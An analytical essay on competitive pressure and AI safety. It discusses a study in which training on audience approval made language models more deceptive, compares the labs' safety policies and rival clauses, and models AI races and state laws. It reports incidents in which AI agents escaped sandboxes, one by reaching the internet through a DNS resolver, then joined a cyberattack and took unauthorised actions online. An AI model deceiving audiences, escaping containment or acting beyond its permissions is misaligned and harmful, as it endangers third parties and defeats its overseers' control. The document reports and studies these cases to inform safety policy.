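In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices. They had two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or stories and evaluated them on a different 1,024.

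For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on each message and chose one. In the simpler method, the researchers discarded the losing message and trained the model to write more like the winning one. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it why a message had worked.

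They then compared the trained models with the originals, using a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful statements. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the training made no difference to the audience's choices.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Problem measured | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
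| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows. Populist campaign statements and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also became more common. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In one news post, a model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, which is a factual error, though "disinformation" is a strong word for it.

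The clearest result is for Qwen on social media, where disinformation almost tripled. If the model wrote one post for each story, about 49 posts contained disinformation after training, compared with 17 before. The result for Llama's sales pitches is much weaker. El and Zou describe it as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but it amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. They ran GPT-4o's checks three times and got similar results, but this shows only that GPT-4o judged the messages consistently.

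Their summary also pairs figures from different experiments. It sets the 14% rise in deception beside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method, under which deception rose by 5.7%. For elections, it sets Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3%, so it doesn't mean customers bought 6.3% more.

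In most of the tests, the models' messages became more successful and less truthful after training, but two results don't fit this trade-off. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the change may have come from further training of any kind. Training a third version on randomly chosen messages would have tested this.

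The simulated audience made deception easier than it would be in a real market. Its members chose between two messages without seeing the original product description or article, so they had no way to catch a false claim. A seller who falsely described a watch case as silicone faced no returns, bad reviews or loss of trust. The experiment fits the column of the earlier cost model in which harm is hard to see, and the results might differ if customers could punish sellers for lying.

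El and Zou tested one set of results on people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated customers had realistic preferences, at least for electronics. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and the test didn't measure whether false claims had persuaded them.

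Each pair of messages in training came from the same model, although the paper's subtitle refers to models that "Compete for Audiences". No company was losing customers to a rival, so the experiment is better evidence about training on approval than about how companies respond to competition. It supports OpenAI's explanation of the April update, because in both cases a model learned from people's preferences and became less honest.

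### Products that companies pulled back

A good counterexample would be a company that delayed or withdrew a chatbot for safety reasons while a rival was ahead. OpenAI's reversal in April 2025 and Meta's pause in January 2026 are the closest cases, but neither quite qualifies.

OpenAI withdrew a popular but flattering ChatGPT update within days and without a court order, much faster than Facebook cut the extra weight on angry reactions. But the flattery was obvious to anyone who used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could restore the version from a week earlier. The reversal probably lost it few users, and nothing suggests that it was behind a competitor at the time. OpenAI had also released the update despite its own testers' doubts.

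Meta's pause was a larger sacrifice because it took a product away from an entire group of users. It came after months of criticism, while an FTC inquiry was under way and New Mexico's trial was due to begin the following month. Meta may have been concerned about teenagers, the jury or both. There is no evidence that a rival was taking teenage users from its AI characters, so the pause doesn't show what Meta would do if one were. By August 2026, Meta was promoting an always-on AI agent that would handle people's sleep data and footage from their homes, so its caution about characters for teenagers did not extend to its other AI products.

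## Written safety commitments at AI labs

Meta was reacting to events when it paused its AI characters for teenagers in January 2026, and nobody outside the company could have predicted what would make it act. Some frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have tried to settle such decisions in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The labs also discuss competitors openly in these policies, which social media platforms rarely did in public.

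### What a frontier safety policy promises

A typical policy names a capability threshold, meaning something a model might become able to do, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. It sets out the safeguards the lab must have once a model crosses the threshold, and the conditions for releasing the model or continuing to develop it. The lab makes these promises before it knows which model will cross a threshold or how much a delay would hurt it.

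OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI must not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model could do damage before release, so safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had.

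OpenAI itself decides when it has met that condition. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The framework applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the harm that families and states attribute to consumer chatbots does not meet that definition.

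Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were ready. The version that took effect in July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most clearly on AI that automates research. A model falls into this category if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour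 and publish reports on the risk. This plan is mostly a list of activities, and Anthropic could complete all of them without achieving the result it recommends.

Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, a model does not cross it if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this, since it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But changing the definition can determine whether a safeguard applies, just as changing a classifier threshold can in a feed.

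Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, has similar thresholds called critical capability levels. It links them to security measures and to a safety review before release.

### How the rival clauses differ

A rival clause lets a lab relax a requirement if a competitor proceeds without one. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. Under the framework's conditions for such a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

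Facebook was under no comparable restraint when it switched off its emergency election measures. But two of OpenAI's conditions become easier to satisfy as the industry becomes less safe. The weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI can lower its own while keeping them stronger than the rival's. And once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, another one adds less to the overall risk. If five labs in turn each raised the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, each could call its own contribution small, even though the total increase was five points.

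The clause alone can't start such a decline, though. If every lab had it, none could use it until somebody broke the rules by releasing an unprotected model.

Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little unless every relevant lab adopts them. Under the framework, Google's own adoption of these safeguards may depend on what other labs do.

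Since February 2026, Anthropic has firmly committed to delaying a model only if the model crosses the research threshold and either Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors behave well.

| Situation | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is clearly ahead | Keep the required safeguards | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Keep the required safeguards | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
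| A close rival has weak safeguards | May relax requirements, but must stay above the rival | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most because a company loses the most by keeping a promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. In that case, OpenAI's text still imposes a requirement, while Anthropic's leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies. It also concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, so the promises in the first two rows may seldom take effect.

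### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy on 24 February. The old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer).

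Anthropic's withdrawal of a promise passes the first two parts of the attribution test more clearly than any of the feed cases. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason in the policy itself, whereas the best evidence about a feed was an email in which a Meta executive worried about staying competitive in Asia. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Nobody has measured any resulting harm, and according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

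Anthropic's argument depends on it being more careful than whoever would take its place. Every lab can believe this about itself, and if they all reason this way, none of them will stop. Anthropic's point about safety research is stronger, since a lab without frontier models can't easily study them. That is a good reason not to stop for years, but a much weaker reason not to delay for a few weeks.

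Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and older versions warned that the company might lower its safeguards if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Critics reply that the old text still read as an unconditional promise to stop at definite points. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments it found reasonable. But he credited the company for admitting this openly, which he thought much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

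Anthropic had come close to doing that in May 2025. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic did record the change in its changelog and argued, without mentioning any rival, that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

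The policy has changed in other ways since February. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened oversight by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it narrowed oversight by promising to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Outsiders know about both changes only because Anthropic publishes each revision.

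On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The group counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't all have the same complaint.

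Anthropic had answered a similar criticism in August, arguing that its commitment to safety hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This is hard to accept in full. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July in which its safety tests led to intrusions. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found that recent models from both companies took unauthorised actions on the internet.

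### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
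|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers the attack and shuts the agents down |
| Late July | It pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It decides that Astra, an unreleased model, may have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | It announces the pause and new safeguards |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical |
| By 11 September | Astra is on sale |
| 20 September | Another agent escapes, and OpenAI pauses again |
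| 1 October | The second pause ends |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned training run on hold, and describes "great cost and delays" to its research. The company's new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. At that rate, a lab that spent $1 billion running its models would spend roughly another $200 million monitoring them.

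OpenAI slowed its main product for safety while a rival was pulling ahead. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to investors' figures that Liu reported, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. None of the companies in the feed cases slowed its main product for safety while in such a weak position.

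But it is less clear that the written promise caused the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. According to Kahn, however, the pause began in late July, before OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI would probably have had to respond to the attack on Hugging Face in some way even without the promise. It had also expected to update its framework before any model reached that threshold, and in August it was still planning the rewrite.

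OpenAI continued some work on Astra under the stricter rules during the pause, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the pause would delay later models but not the next releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for release, so the company may well have met its own conditions, but outsiders couldn't easily check. Liu quoted sceptics who wondered whether labs might start blaming safety for training runs that had simply gone badly.

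The second pause was shorter but broader. An agent that should have had no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether and admitted that the escape had exposed a gap in its network controls. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

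According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The agent escaped about a month after the August safeguards took effect, so although OpenAI had paused as promised, it had not solved the problem that led to the pause.

### Testing the comparison with feeds

Labs face at least as much financial pressure as the platforms did. Meta was very profitable when it shelved its plan to hide like counts, and could have absorbed the lost advertising revenue. OpenAI lost almost twice as much as it earned in the second quarter of 2026, so it depends on investors who compare it with Anthropic. OpenAI could therefore lose funding for its next model, as well as users, if a protection slows its progress.

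Users can't see most of a lab's protections, just as they couldn't see Facebook's demotions. A customer who asks ChatGPT to summarise a contract can't tell whether OpenAI monitors its training runs. Some outsiders can detect a lab's failures, however, whereas a private message to a teenager on Instagram leaves no trace that strangers can find. Kahn reported that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

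The position of safety staff at AI labs is only partly similar to that at Meta. According to Motyl, Meta's safety staff needed the agreement of the team in charge of Reels. OpenAI's safety group reports to the company's leaders and doesn't need a product team's consent, but under the framework it can't delay a decision. At Anthropic, a designated officer approves relevant decisions on development and release. On paper, both arrangements are better than giving the product team a veto. At OpenAI, though, the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for the company's revenue.

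The labs differ from the social media companies in that their policies are public. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023 and lists the changes in each, whereas Meta gave no reason for most of the fourteen demotion guidelines it removed. Publication gives critics something to quote and makes a silent reversal harder, but it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its most important promise. It may even have encouraged the withdrawal, since a lab that expects people to hold it to its commitments has a reason to make weaker ones.

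AI labs also differ from social media companies in their use of outside evaluators. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. OpenAI brings in third parties when it thinks deeper testing of a model is necessary and feasible. Meta will have an auditor for its protections for teenagers only because of a court settlement. But both labs choose their own reviewers, with Anthropic's choice subject to its trust's approval, and the reviewers cannot stop a release. Anthropic's annual compliance review checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not judge the results.

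The biggest difference between social media platforms and AI labs is in the harms they try to prevent. Platforms could count bullying comments or unwanted messages, but a lab cannot run a holdout experiment to measure whether a safeguard prevents a catastrophe. Without that data, the safeguard is easier to dismiss, because it may seem useless until it is needed.

Companies also have too little incentive to prevent harms larger than they could pay for. A safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.1% would be worth $1 billion a year to society. But if the lab could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, the safeguard would save it an average of only $100 million a year in damages. A lab that cared only about money would therefore reject the safeguard if it cost $300 million a year. Executives may have other reasons to prevent a disaster, since it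 could also destroy their company or kill them. Near misses can also provide a warning, as the July attack did, if a lab discovers and discloses them.

Business customers might reward safety where social media users did not. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its records has a strong interest in the agent obeying instructions. In the earlier cost model, revenue from such customers would cover the cost of making the product safer. However, banks pay for reliable service, and most of OpenAI's escapes happened in internal tests, so a customer could be satisfied with the product while the lab trained its next model carelessly.

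Individual customers do not seem to have left OpenAI after the attack. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity.

### Founder control

A founder with enough votes can accept lower profits without fear of dismissal. Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes at Meta throughout the feed cases, so no shareholder could have forced him to allow cosmetic surgery filters or leave like counts visible. Both times, he chose the option that was better for growth. His control also meant that staff who wanted a protection had nobody else to appeal to.

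Anthropic's planned structure further divides power between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote.

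This should protect a safety policy from impatient shareholders better than Meta's structure does, because the trustees have less to gain from growth and the founders have promised to give most of their gains away. But when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it blamed competitors rather than shareholders, and no share structure affects what OpenAI or Google does. The trust already existed then, and the policy requires the board only to consult the trust about changes. The company also needs enormous amounts of money for computing, so investors can influence it by refusing to invest more, even if they can't outvote the founders.

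### A mathematical model of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams that each want to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Taking no precautions therefore improves a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster certain if it wins.

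A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by setting its safety just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

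s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader chooses less safety when the race is closer. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), again up to 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Skills unknown | Skills known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
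| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Knowing who is ahead also raises it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can calculate how much safety to sacrifice. Doubling μ, which makes differences in skill larger, has the same effect as halving enmity (e), because sacrificing safety then helps a team less.

The percentages aren't forecasts for real labs, because the model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. OpenAI's monitoring costs fit the assumption about speed, but its pauses suggest that labs discover some risks only after something goes wrong. The model also leaves out laws, agreements and any second round in which a careless team could lose customers.

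The model gives labs a stronger incentive to avoid harm than Meta had, because the winner loses everything in a disaster, whereas Meta could profit from a feed that harmed some of its users. The teams still take large risks because they fear losing. The model also predicts that a lab will cut more corners if it persuades itself that its rivals would misuse AI, because that belief raises its e, which measures how bad it thinks a rival's win would be.

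### State laws

Several American states have started to turn voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

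These laws cover all the large American labs, so a lab that obeys them doesn't lose customers to a large competitor that is free to ignore them. But the laws mostly let each lab write its own standard. Meta's settlement over teenagers sets numerical limits on the share of users it may misclassify, whereas SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

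A lab's legally binding commitments may also be in a different document from the one people know. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53. A lab could therefore weaken a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law, if the legal document never included that promise.

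Fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. As with Australia's age limit for social media, such a law will probably work best where a breach is easy to see. Anyone can check whether a lab has published a framework, but checking whether it reported every escape from a sandbox is much harder. The Illinois audits may help with that if the auditors can examine internal records.

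### Slowing down together

None of these laws requires labs to slow down at the same time. Siddiqui reported that, at a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes an interview in which Altman urged companies to set competition aside and suggested that a joint plan might come soon. He conceded that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The frontier companies had already signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

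On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then get worse products or pay more. Public statements of support aren't necessarily an agreement, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But a joint pause would look more like an illegal agreement the more specific and enforceable it became.

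Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could be risky because companies might use safety talks to protect their profits. A government could avoid much of this problem by imposing the same requirement on every lab, since the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

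OpenAI now favours combining collective action by labs with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed in October. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company would have developers show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. This argument is similar to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise in February, although OpenAI had by then paused alone twice.

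Labs need a common measure to tell when one of them has reached a shared threshold and to check that rivals are keeping an agreement. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and has decided to publish how its own scores changed over time. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous, so publishing scores without a binding agreement could encourage labs that are slightly behind to take more risks.
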